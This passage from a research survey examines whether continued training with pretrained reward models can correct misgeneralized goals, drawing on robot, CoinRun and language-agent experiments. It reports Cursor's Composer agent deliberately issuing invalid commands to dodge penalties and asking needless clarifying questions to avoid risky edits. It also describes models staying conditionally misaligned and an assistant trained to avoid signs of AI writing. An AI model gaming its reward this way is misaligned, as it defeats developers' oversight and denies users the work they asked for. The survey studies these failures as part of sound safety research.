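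Two comparisons suggest that broad pretraining accounted for much of the reward's ability to generalize. Ghasemipour and colleagues repeated the simulated block task with rewards from weaker versions of PaLI. A version that started from random weights hardly improved the policy when demonstrations were scarce. Another, which started from a vision model and a language model that had never trained together, also produced clearly worse policies. The full PaLI reward led to a better policy with 20 percent of the demonstrations than this version did with 80 percent. They also took a policy and a reward tuned on real camera images and let the policy practise in the simulator, which looks different. Success rose from about 22 to 59 percent, and it rose much faster with the full PaLI reward.

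### Large Reward Models: the same attempts under two rewards

Wu and colleagues wanted a reward that engineers could reuse across tasks. They tuned Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, on videos from 24 sources, including real robots, people handling objects, and simulations. Nobody had to label the frames, because a frame 70 percent of the way through a successful video received a progress score of 0.7. They trained separate versions to estimate progress, to judge completion, and to decide which of two frames is closer to the goal.

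Wu and colleagues ran the full loop only in simulation. The reward model stayed frozen, and the system computed a new score every ten steps and reused it in between. A progress score took about 0.36 seconds, while a comparison of two frames took about seven seconds because the model first wrote out its reasoning. After about 768,000 steps of practice, the progress reward raised the success rate from 55.6 to 58.9 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for a reward computed from the simulator's exact state. This gain was larger than with two other reward models, RoboReward and ROBOMETER, but at 3.3 points it was still small. Repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by two to three points, and the team trained only one policy per reward. Adding the three kinds of reward together gave no improvement.

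With real robots, Wu and colleagues ran a single round and replaced reinforcement learning with selective imitation. The robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the reward model then scored frames from each attempt. High-scoring attempts were added to the training data several times. Attempts with moderately high scores were cut off shortly after their best moment before being added, and the rest were discarded. The policy then learned to imitate the selected data. They did this twice with the same attempts, once with scores from their tuned model and once with scores from the original Qwen3-VL. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

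| Task | Before | After, original Qwen3-VL | After, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

On the drawer task, one reward raised the success rate by 15 points and the other lowered it by 28, although the attempts and the training method were the same. Updating a deployed policy with a wrong reward can therefore make it much worse, even if the reward comes from a capable general model that does very well on another task.

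No one has to score attempts in this system, but people still have to provide the demonstrations for the starting policy. The failures that Wu and colleagues illustrate are failures of skill, in which the robot set the giraffe down beside the bowl or could not grasp the tissue.

### More reliable robots, with people or rules as judges

The most reliable results come from systems whose rewards are not pretrained. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm eight delicate tasks, including flipping a toy egg with a spatula, plugging in a string of lights and potting a pool ball. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, the arm succeeded in all 30 trials of every task, up from an average of 20.5 before practice.

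The system starts from π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, which it first tunes on 10 to 40 demonstrations of the task. In each situation, π0.5 proposes eight short sequences of movements, a₁ to a₈. A small second network suggests a limited correction to each, e₁ to e₈. A critic then estimates the reward that each of the 16 candidates would bring, and the robot carries out the best:

a* = argmax Q(s, a), over a in {a₁, …, a₈, a₁ + e₁, …, a₈ + e₈}

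The small network learns to propose corrections that the critic rates highly, while π0.5 keeps training with its original imitation objective. When the researchers froze π0.5 and trained only the other parts, the arm did not reach 30 out of 30 in the same amount of practice.

The reward comes from rules that engineers wrote for each task. These rules recognize success with more than 95 percent accuracy. The candy-scooping rule counts pixels of the right colours. The cube-lifting rule checks that the gripper has risen above a certain height while partly closed, which indicates that it is holding something, but it does not check what. This is harmless when the cube is the only object on the table, but among other objects the rule would reward lifting any that fitted the gripper. Dong and colleagues note that a learned reward model could replace the rules, though they did not use one in these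 experiments.

People also do a good deal of work in this system. They record the demonstrations, reset several of the tasks by hand, and take over the controls when the robot goes wrong. These takeovers are frequent at first and eventually stop. On the two tasks where the researchers had the arm practice without takeovers, it still scored 30 out of 30 but needed considerably more steps. The robot's faults were again failures of skill, such as poor alignment or too much force.

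Two larger systems pool the experience of many robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that made tea, mixed cocktails, packed shoes and restocked shelves. The robots practised for four hours and received an updated policy after every 50 training steps. The final policy's score averaged 95 percent across the eight tasks and 91 percent on the four long ones, where a policy trained only on demonstrations scored 68 percent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of its recording from shortly before the attempt ended and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The shared policy then trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done in those moments. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, measured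 on two robots that had contributed no training data.

In both fleets, each attempt is labeled a success or a failure. Operators supply the labels and reset the scenes in the 96-robot system, and they step in with corrections in the 16-robot system. These results show that storing experience, updating a shared policy and sending it back to working robots is practical on a large scale. They don't show that a pretrained reward could replace the labels, and they show little about goals. Restocking a shelf does require the robot to find the product named in the instruction among others, but the success rate again combines failures from fetching the wrong product with failures from dropping the right one.

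### Language-model agents trained on live use

The same loop can run on text. An agent that answers messages, runs commands or edits files gets a reaction to nearly everything it does, and a second model can turn that reaction into a reward. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenClaw, a personal assistant. After each action, a separate judge model reads what came next, such as the user's reply or a program's output. It rates the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward. A repeated request suggests the user was dissatisfied, while a passed software test indicates success.

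The judge also condenses advice from users, such as "you should have checked the file first", into hints. The system then compares the probabilities that the agent's model gives to each word of its answer with and without the hint. Training moves the model towards the answer it would have given with the hint. Serving users, judging and training run separately, so nobody has to wait for an update.

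The system can learn from live use, but Wang and colleagues tested the personal assistant on simulated users from different professions. It adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions. The assistant began without knowing what these particular users preferred, so learning their preferences neither fixed incompetence nor corrected a misgeneralized goal. In separate experiments, agents that write software or operate a computer became more competent. A judge that relies on the user's reaction could give +1 to a lie like the one that persuaded Alice to go to the restaurant.

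Cursor, whose Tab system learns from programmers' reactions, also trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes updates as often as every five hours. Each round collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards. Cursor then tests the updated model and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits were 2.3 percent more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 percent. The account doesn't mention using a model as a grader, so it documents live training without a pretrained reward.

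Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor did not want. Training originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on purpose when a task was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

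The agent was competent but did the wrong thing in deployment because its reward was wrong, which makes this a case of reward misspecification. Further training corrected the behaviour, but only after people noticed the problem and rewrote the reward. More training on the original reward would have made the behaviour worse.

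## What counts as correcting a goal

A success rate can rise without any change in the agent's goal. Suppose someone moves the coin in CoinRun and keeps training an agent that has learned to run to the right-hand end of each level. The agent then collects more coins. It may now be pursuing coins, or it may only have learned to jump where the new levels tend to put them, or to die less often on its way to the right. Testing Premise 3, that updates change the goal and not only one behaviour, requires a standard that distinguishes these outcomes.

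A correction can be local, general or lasting. A local correction fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations it has retrained on. A general correction also fixes it in other situations where the intended and misgeneralized goals lead to different behaviour. A lasting correction is a general one that survives later updates. An agent that will keep meeting new situations needs a general correction, and if it also keeps learning, it needs a lasting one.

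### Testing the agent that runs right

One can test for a local correction by running the retrained agent on the moved-coin levels it has practised on and counting how often it gets the coin. The count needs a baseline, because an agent that only moves right will often run into the coin anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple program for *CoinRun* that moves right and sometimes jumps, whatever is on the screen. It got the coin in 55.5 percent of levels with randomly placed coins. An agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the end, got it in 59.1 percent, so nearly all of its apparent success was accidental. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to such an agent and found that it earned almost the same reward. A locally corrected agent should collect clearly more coins when it can see them than when it cannot.

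A test for a general correction needs new levels, and they have to be levels where the two goals come apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise. Let V^R(π; θ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ under the intended goal R. A level is distinguishing if some policy π̃ that is the best possible for the substitute goal falls more than a set amount C short of the best possible for the intended one:

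V^R(π̃; θ) < max_π V^R(π; θ) − C

A level can distinguish an agent pursuing the coin from one heading for the end if the coin is on a high ledge away from the direct route. If the coin is in the only corridor to the right, an agent heading for the end would pick it up anyway.

The test levels should also differ in kind from the retraining levels. If retraining put coins on the ground in the middle of the level, the test could put them high up or behind the starting point. The test should also separate the coin from its features, such as its color. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. A retrained CoinRun agent might likewise chase anything yellow, and no one would notice until a level contained another yellow object.

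Some test levels should resemble the original training levels. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after being fine-tuned on insecure code. After further fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the models could pass the standard tests but could still give harmful answers when a prompt contained reminders of code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The fine-tuning was supervised, not reinforcement learning, and the bad behaviour came from bad examples. But a CoinRun agent could fail in a similar way, by seeking the coin in levels that resemble its retraining and running right in levels that resemble its original training.

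Researchers can test whether a correction lasts by taking an agent that has passed the general test, training it further, and repeating the test at intervals. The test is more demanding if the further training puts the coin back at the right-hand end. Running right then earns full reward again, so the reward no longer favours the corrected goal, and the network could drift back to running right, which was easier to learn. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model that keeps learning may adapt to an evaluation that people run on it repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into its training. Each repetition should therefore use fresh levels, and the agent should not train on them.

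### What quick tuning settles

Under Shah and colleagues' test, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if a little tuning, compared with training from scratch, would make the model achieve the intended goal. Local correction follows almost directly from this test. If the CoinRun agent passes it, a little tuning on a correct score will make the agent collect moved coins. If tuning turned out to be slow, the failure would count as a capability failure instead.

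Local correction is therefore fast partly by definition, so observing that speed adds little support to the argument for continued training. The speed also depends on what counts as tuning. Shah and colleagues include fine-tuning on a small amount of data, and even a change of prompt. A robot that practises on its own attempts has a harder task, because it first has to produce an attempt worth reinforcing.

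The definition applies to one setting at one moment, so a goal corrected in one setting may still be wrong in others, or may not stay corrected. Shah and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a flight-booking assistant that scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest total. The user, Alice, dislikes all three. In the past she chose two nonstop night flights, but only because the alternatives had stops. From these choices, the assistant learned weights of 1 for cost, −5 for a stop and 2 for a night flight. It reproduces both of her choices, but it favours expensive night flights.

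Suppose Alice now picks a nonstop daytime flight costing 4 over a nonstop night flight costing 8. The assistant would have scored these at 4 and 10 and booked the wrong one. Retraining could change its weights to 1, −7 and −5, which still fit Alice's earlier choices. The daytime flight then scores 4 and the night flight 3, so the assistant books the right one. But the weight on cost is still positive, so if offered two nonstop daytime flights, the assistant would book the more expensive one. The correction is local, and Alice would have to make another choice, between a cheap and an expensive daytime flight, to expose the rest of the error.

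### Agents that met the difference during training

Most of the evidence on general correction comes from agents that trained on varied situations from the start. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. When only 2 percent of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues instead trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and these agents learned to find it anywhere in the level. This is encouraging for general correction because the agents handled positions far outside their training range.

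Some games need a larger share of distinguishing levels than CoinRun did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three other games, in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests with keys. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1 percent was enough. Langosco and colleagues found similar persistence in a maze where the cheese lay somewhere in a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, well after the corner had stopped being a perfect guide.

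An agent can ignore rare evidence because doing so barely lowers its average reward. With rewards scaled to between 0 and 1 per level, a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. If α is the share of levels that are distinguishing, its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within a small distance ε of the best possible average, so if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. The wrong goal can therefore survive, but the calculation doesn't estimate how often it will. For a deployed agent, α is the share of distinguishing levels among those it encounters. If the coin is out of place in one level in 200, an agent that always runs right loses at most half a percent of the available reward.

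Developers can raise that share by replaying the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In one of the cheese games, methods that did this prevented the wrong goal when only 1 percent of levels distinguished it from the intended one, while ordinary training did not. But these methods depend on an accurate estimate of the best possible reward. In the game with keys and chests, one method based this estimate on the agent's own best attempts, which were poor, and did worse than ordinary training.

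Shah and colleagues trained agents in their Monster Gridworld on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. The 25-step agent kept collecting useless shields. In 200-step tests, the 100-step agent behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The 100-step agent had already trained in situations without monsters, so the second half of a 200-step test was mostly familiar. Its success is good evidence that the right experience produces the right behaviour, but it does little to show that the behaviour extends to other kinds of situation.

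In all of these comparisons, each agent started from scratch, so none had a wrong goal to unlearn. The results show what a network can learn from experience that separates the goals, but an agent that has already spent millions of steps running to the right may respond differently to the same experience.

### Retraining agents that already had the wrong goal

In the never-ending forest simulation, Shah and colleagues did follow one learner through a change of goal, with the true reward. They measured how strongly it sought trees at different points in training by placing it in new episodes with between one and ten trees. Let ρ be the reward it collected, ρ_b the reward of a random policy, and ρ_g that of a policy that cuts as fast as it can. Its affinity for trees was

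a = (ρ − ρ_b) / (ρ_g − ρ_b)

so 0 means indifference and 1 means maximum greed. At its first peak of reward, the agent still sought trees when only one to three were left. After the collapse of the forest and a long period with almost no reward, its affinity was near zero with up to six trees and rose sharply from seven. Continued training had replaced fast cutting with sustainable cutting, and the change showed up in test episodes as well as in the forest itself. Those episodes were close to the ones it had trained on, so they say little about more distant situations.

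Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a reward from a pretrained model. They trained a mouse to find cheese somewhere in the upper right part of a maze, and paused training after two thirds of the 75 million steps. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, 300 of the mouse's attempts as grids of numbers with lists of moves, and asked how the training might go wrong elsewhere. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4's answer included the possibility that the mouse could be learning the location instead of the cheese. The researchers then recorded 158 of the mouse's attempts in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, without training it there.

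GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these attempts. It tended to choose whichever attempt came second, so the researchers had it compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They fitted a reward model to these preferences and used it for the last third of training. They then tested the mouse with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, and compared it with a mouse trained on the game's own reward throughout.

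The mouse trained on GPT-4's preferences found the cheese more often than the ordinary mouse in seven settings and matched it in three others. The settings differed in the size of the region where the cheese could lie during training. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where cheese and corner were indistinguishable, and the gain shrank above size 4 because the ordinary mouse increasingly learned to seek the cheese anyway. When the researchers gave the game's reward and GPT-4's equal weight, the benefit disappeared for regions smaller than 4. They suggest that the game's reward drowned out the occasional mild penalties for heading to the corner.

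This is a general correction, since the mouse improved in mazes it had never trained in. GPT-4 also achieved it despite limited skill at the task. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese for 77 of 100 paths, half of which did reach it, and solved only 10 percent of the mazes it tried itself. But the researchers deliberately resumed training in the original environment, before any deployment, to cover cases in which developers cannot change the training environment. The failure with a region of size 1 shows that a better reward cannot help much when the agent never enters a situation where its two possible goals score differently. It is not evidence against training after deployment, because a deployed agent would update on its experience in the new mazes, where the cheese and the corner are usually far apart.

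Armstrong and colleagues came closer to continued training after deployment. They let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. An algorithm called ACE compared this experience with the agent's rewarded and unrewarded experience from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin reward. The agent then trained on that reward for 100,000 steps in the new environment. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

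| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary agent, no retraining | 59.1% |
| ACE agent pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE agent after a person picked the coin | 71.7% |

Retraining took 0.05 percent as many steps as the original 200 million, which fits the idea that local correction is fast. The behaviour also changed in kind. The ordinary agent passed the coin and jumped forever against the right-hand wall, while the retrained agent went back for the coin, though it still missed it in more than a quarter of levels. The test levels were new but of the same type as the retraining levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether the correction survived later updates. The reward came from a proprietary algorithm and one human choice, not from a model pretrained on broad data.

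An agent can also do better without changing its goal. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved its performance, although when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Tests of whether a goal has been corrected should therefore be run without such help.

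No published experiment appears to have tested the whole proposal. To do so, researchers would have to take an agent with a misgeneralized goal and retrain it in its new environment on a pretrained reward. They would then have to check its behaviour in other situations where the intended and misgeneralized goals lead to different behaviour, and after later updates.

### Old goals beneath new ones

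The closest recent evidence comes from Brown and Young, who retrained maze agents on a second goal with the true reward. When the goal changed, the agents' reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. They had learned the new goal by the standard of local correction, but in mazes with pairs of objects, many still pursued features of the old goal. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds.

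Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. Let w be the list of these values and φ a list with a 1 for each feature of the new goal and a 0 for every other feature. Training raises the new goal's worth until it reaches some target T. If all features are equally easy to learn, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(T − φ · w_old) / ‖φ‖²] φ

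Training changes only the values of the features in φ. If T = 10 and all values start at zero, training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 5 each. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 5 each and leaves blue and diamond at 5. The agent reliably fetches red crosses, but in a maze with both objects, it values the blue diamond just as much.

After the second stage of training, the agent can still value the old goal more than the new one. Suppose the first goal is a red diamond and the second is a red cross. The first stage gives red and diamond 5 each, so the red cross is worth 5 when the second stage begins. The second stage adds only 2.5 to red and 2.5 to cross, which leaves the red cross worth 10 and the red diamond worth 12.5. The real agents showed the same tendencies: a shared feature became more valuable, and the new feature that came with it gained less than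 it would have alone. The full model, in which some features are easier to learn than others, correctly predicted about 88 percent of agents' choices between two objects.

These agents never saw the old object during their second stage of training. When both objects are present, the model predicts that each update will change the values in proportion to

(1 − p_new) φ_new − p_old φ_old

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the agent goes to each object. The second term lowers the value of the old goal, but only while the agent still sometimes chooses it and loses reward by doing so. Retraining in CoinRun is closer to this case, since every level has a right-hand end. Levels in which running right means missing the coin should weaken the old goal. Levels in which the coin lies on the way should not, because the agent never has to choose.

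The comparison is limited because both of Brown and Young's goals were intended at the time, the mazes were small, and they trained each agent only once. But the experiment shows that reward can fully recover while the old goal remains.

### Whether a correction lasts

Later training can damage behaviour that it never targets, because a network uses many of the same weights in different situations. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide an agent's situations into close ones, which it meets early in an attempt, and far ones, which it reaches only through the close ones. While the agent is learning to handle the close situations, it rarely visits the far ones, but updates still change its behaviour there. Nothing corrects the damage until the agent reaches those situations.

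In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. It could already do the last two. Under ordinary fine-tuning, it lost these skills while learning the first two, and did hardly better than an arm that learned everything from scratch. In the dungeon game NetHack, ordinary fine-tuning lowered a policy's score by about 5,000 points, and the score did not recover. These experiments measured skills, but a corrected goal is also behaviour stored in shared weights. If later CoinRun levels began with a difficult new obstacle, the agent might rarely get far enough to find a coin off its route, and its coin-seeking could decay in the meantime.

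Wołczyk and colleagues reduced forgetting by penalizing departures from the earlier policy π*. Two of their methods add a term of the form

L = E_s [ KL( π*(s) ‖ π(s) ) ]

where KL measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ in situation s. In behavioural cloning, the situations come from π*'s earlier training. In kickstarting, they come from whatever the current policy is meeting now. With cloning, the arm completed all four tasks in 80 percent of attempts. Kickstarting doubled the NetHack score to more than 10,000, but failed with the arm, because it also made the arm copy π* on the two tasks that π* could not do.

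The same methods can preserve a wrong goal. If π* is the agent that runs right, kickstarting would train the fine-tuned agent to run right in the levels where it should be learning to turn back for the coin. Cloning is less harmful but, like the imitation term in RoboFuME, it keeps rewarding agreement with behaviour that fits both goals. To make a correction last, developers would have to replace π* with the corrected policy, which is only safe after that policy has passed a test for general correction.

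Chan thinks forgetting is less of a problem in large models because they have more capacity, their tasks interfere less with each other, and developers can replay earlier data. These advantages may help policies built on large pretrained models more than a small CoinRun network. The critic, the part of an agent that estimates future reward, could also undo a correction. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent's critic gave high estimates to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. If retraining fixed the agent's movements before it fixed these estimates, later updates could teach the agent to head for the end again. Comparing the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin would be an easy additional check.

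Continued training can also create new goals, even when the agent has forgotten nothing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen in agents built from language models. The first is that developers lose control over the training data after release. The essay cites an OpenClaw-RL experiment that trained an assistant to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

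The second is that an agent may reorganize its own values. Someone who starts from ordinary moral intuitions may come to see them all as special cases of one principle, such as maximizing welfare, and then reach conclusions that most people reject. An agent might do the same when its goals conflict or its instructions do not cover a situation. A chatbot without memory loses such conclusions when the conversation ends, but an agent that keeps learning could store them. The third is that a change in one agent can spread to many copies through shared memories or weight updates.

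This argument is about future systems, and its three parts do not apply equally. A cloth-folding robot learns from whatever its job rewards but does not reflect on its values. Fleets of robots already share weight updates. According to the essay, the risks are likely to be much greater when updates are hard to interpret and can take a model arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. The essay suggests that developers could repeat a small amount of training on the model's intended character before each redeployment, perhaps daily. For CoinRun, the equivalent would be to include some moved-coin levels in every round of updates, with a reward that still scores them correctly.

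## Whether pretrained rewards judge new situations correctly

Continued training can replace a wrong goal only if the reward favours the intended one in the new environment. This is premise 1, and a reward can meet it without being accurate. Let R̂(τ) be the total score that the pretrained reward gives to an attempt τ. The premise concerns the difference between its average scores for two kinds of attempt:

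Δ = E[R̂(τ) | intended goal] − E[R̂(τ) | misgeneralized goal]

Updates favour the intended goal if Δ is clearly positive. A reward that gives every attempt half the correct score still meets this condition, because halving Δ does not change its sign.

With a yes/no reward, Δ is the share of intended attempts that earn a 1 minus the share of wrong-goal attempts that do. RoboFuME's reward for the cloth-covering task was inaccurate but still favoured success. It rewarded 19 percent of the images that showed success and only 6 percent of the others, and practice helped. An accurate reward can still fail to favour the intended goal. In 100 hypothetical attempts on CoinRun levels with moved coins, 50 agents might get the coin, 45 die on the way and 5 run past the coin to the end. A reward that gives every survivor a 1 is right 95 times, but Δ is zero because it rewards all the agents that run past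 the coin as well as all those that get it.

A reward model may have to judge unfamiliar scenes, such as those with a new robot, camera angle or object. It may also have to judge unfamiliar behaviour, because robot recordings contain many successes and some clumsy failures but few skilful performances of the wrong task. A deployed agent with a misgeneralized goal can perform the wrong task skilfully in an unfamiliar scene.

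### How a reward model learns the wrong cue

A reward model is a network fitted to examples, so it can misgeneralize for the same reason as the CoinRun agent. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a learned reward that depends on a feature that only accompanied success in its training data, and cites CoinRun as a parallel case. Suppose engineers trained a reward model on videos of the original CoinRun levels. "The agent has reached the coin" and "the agent has reached the wall" would fit every label equally well. If the model learned to reward reaching the wall, it would give full reward to an agent that ran past a moved coin to the wall, and further training on this misspecified reward would strengthen the wrong goal.

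*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards fitted to people's preferences between attempts at a task. Irrelevant features, noise in the stated preferences and an incomplete view of the situation all made the reward more likely to depend on the wrong things.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways a reward learned from demonstrations can fail. If people always keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the reward may favor avoiding laptops, when they wanted to keep liquids away from electronics. Or the reward may reflect their preference correctly on the objects in the demonstrations but give arbitrary scores to new objects.

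Robot demonstrations tie several cues together. As a successful recording runs, time passes, the arm moves, objects approach their targets and the task gets closer to completion. Many reward models, like Wu and colleagues', learn progress from each frame's position in a successful video. Frame t of T receives the label

p_t = t / T

A model could fit these labels perfectly by reading only a clock, so nothing in the data favors tracking the state of the task instead.

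The cues stop occurring together mainly in failures, and robot datasets contain few of these. In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) explain that failures take up robot time and can damage hardware, and that researchers usually filter them out because they want expert behaviour to imitate. They tested three reward models on real robot attempts that people had already scored, and measured how often a model put two attempts in the same order as the person. Guessing would give 0.5. The models reached 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, but only 0.52 to 0.62 on using tools. In a separate test, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. All three models gave high scores even though the robot hit the bowl.

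Tian and colleagues accept that models pretrained on the web have already seen plenty of accidents, but argue that such footage does not show which robot behaviours people would penalize. Their results give this some support. Giving GPT-5 written descriptions of common failures hardly improved its rankings. Adding videos of real robot failures raised its accuracy on simple tasks by about 8 percent, and adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt raised its accuracy by about 10 percent even on the hardest tasks. A lack of information in the images cannot fully explain the errors, since people judged the same attempts without any sense of touch or force.

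### RoboReward: failures made from successful videos

Lee and colleagues dealt with the shortage by turning successes into failures. Their reward model, RoboReward, scores whole attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Most of its training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. They took at most 1,200 videos from each dataset in the collection and gave them all a 5. They then created lower-scoring examples in two ways.

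The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model describes what happens, and a language model proposes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot handled the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" gets none. Another model call then rejects examples whose score does not fit the scoring rules. The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the task is finished.

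Lee and colleagues also added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on tasks of their own choosing. Altogether, they tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters, on 45,072 scored examples. No task description in the test set appeared in training, and a person checked each of its 2,831 examples. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score r̂ and the correct score r:

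MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. The average was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.892 for the untuned eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data. Error varied widely between robots and scenes. RoboReward's was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot, about twice its average, and GPT-5's ranged from 0.283 to 1.366. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the average how well a model will judge a robot's performance in a particular new kitchen.

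Training without the made-up failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450, though its error on the RoboArena videos stayed about the same. Real failures from a single type of robot apparently did not teach the model to judge other types. However, much of the test set consists of relabelled and shortened videos made by the same procedure as the made-up failures, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with that procedure.

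Lee and colleagues also had a real robot arm practise two tasks that were new to it, and compared three sources of reward. The figures are success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's scores were good enough to improve the policy considerably on unfamiliar tasks without anyone labelling the attempts. The low starting success rates suggest that the arm mostly lacked skill, so the experiment did not test Δ for a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal.

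### Robometer: learning from comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained their reward model, Robometer, on videos that included failures nobody had scored. Judging how far a failed attempt had got at each moment is hard, but people can easily tell that a success was better. Robometer therefore learns progress from successful videos, in which frame t of T is labelled t/T, and learns preferences from pairs of videos. The training data include more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, as well as videos of people.

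The pairs come from three sources:

- **Different outcomes.** Two videos share an instruction, but one robot did better. The worse one may be a real failure with no score.
- **Different tasks.** Two videos show different tasks, and the model receives the instruction for one of them. It has to prefer the matching video and give the other zero progress throughout.
- **Rewound video.** One video is a normal section of a success, and the other plays part of it backwards, with falling progress labels.

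The second source is the most relevant to misgeneralized goals, because it trains the model to give no reward to a skilful performance of the wrong task. Robometer also receives exactly eight frames of each video, so it cannot use the length of an attempt as a sign of quality.

For the test, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected 976 new recordings at three institutions. They show six types of body, counting human hands, and three of the six were absent from Robometer's training data. Two measures are important here. Value-order correlation, or VOC, is the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in successful videos. Kendall's τ measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task:

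τ = (C − D) / N

where C is the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order and N the number of all pairs. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0 on average.

Robometer reached a τ of 0.64, while the two versions of RoboReward reached 0.50 and 0.47. Retraining Robometer with different data shows where the improvement came from:

| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ |
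|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With preferences, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ability to rank attempts doubled while VOC barely changed. A model can therefore give steadily rising scores to successful videos without being good at telling success from failure, which is the ability premise 1 depends on.

When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used RoboReward to train a robot arm, the model often gave the maximum score when the arm had picked up the wrong object. When they used Robometer instead, the arm's success rate rose from 20 to 85 percent, and the arm learned to avoid mistakes such as collisions and moving the wrong object. This is the most direct sign so far that a pretrained reward can correct something like a wrong goal, although the success rate does not show how much of the gain came from choosing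 the right object.

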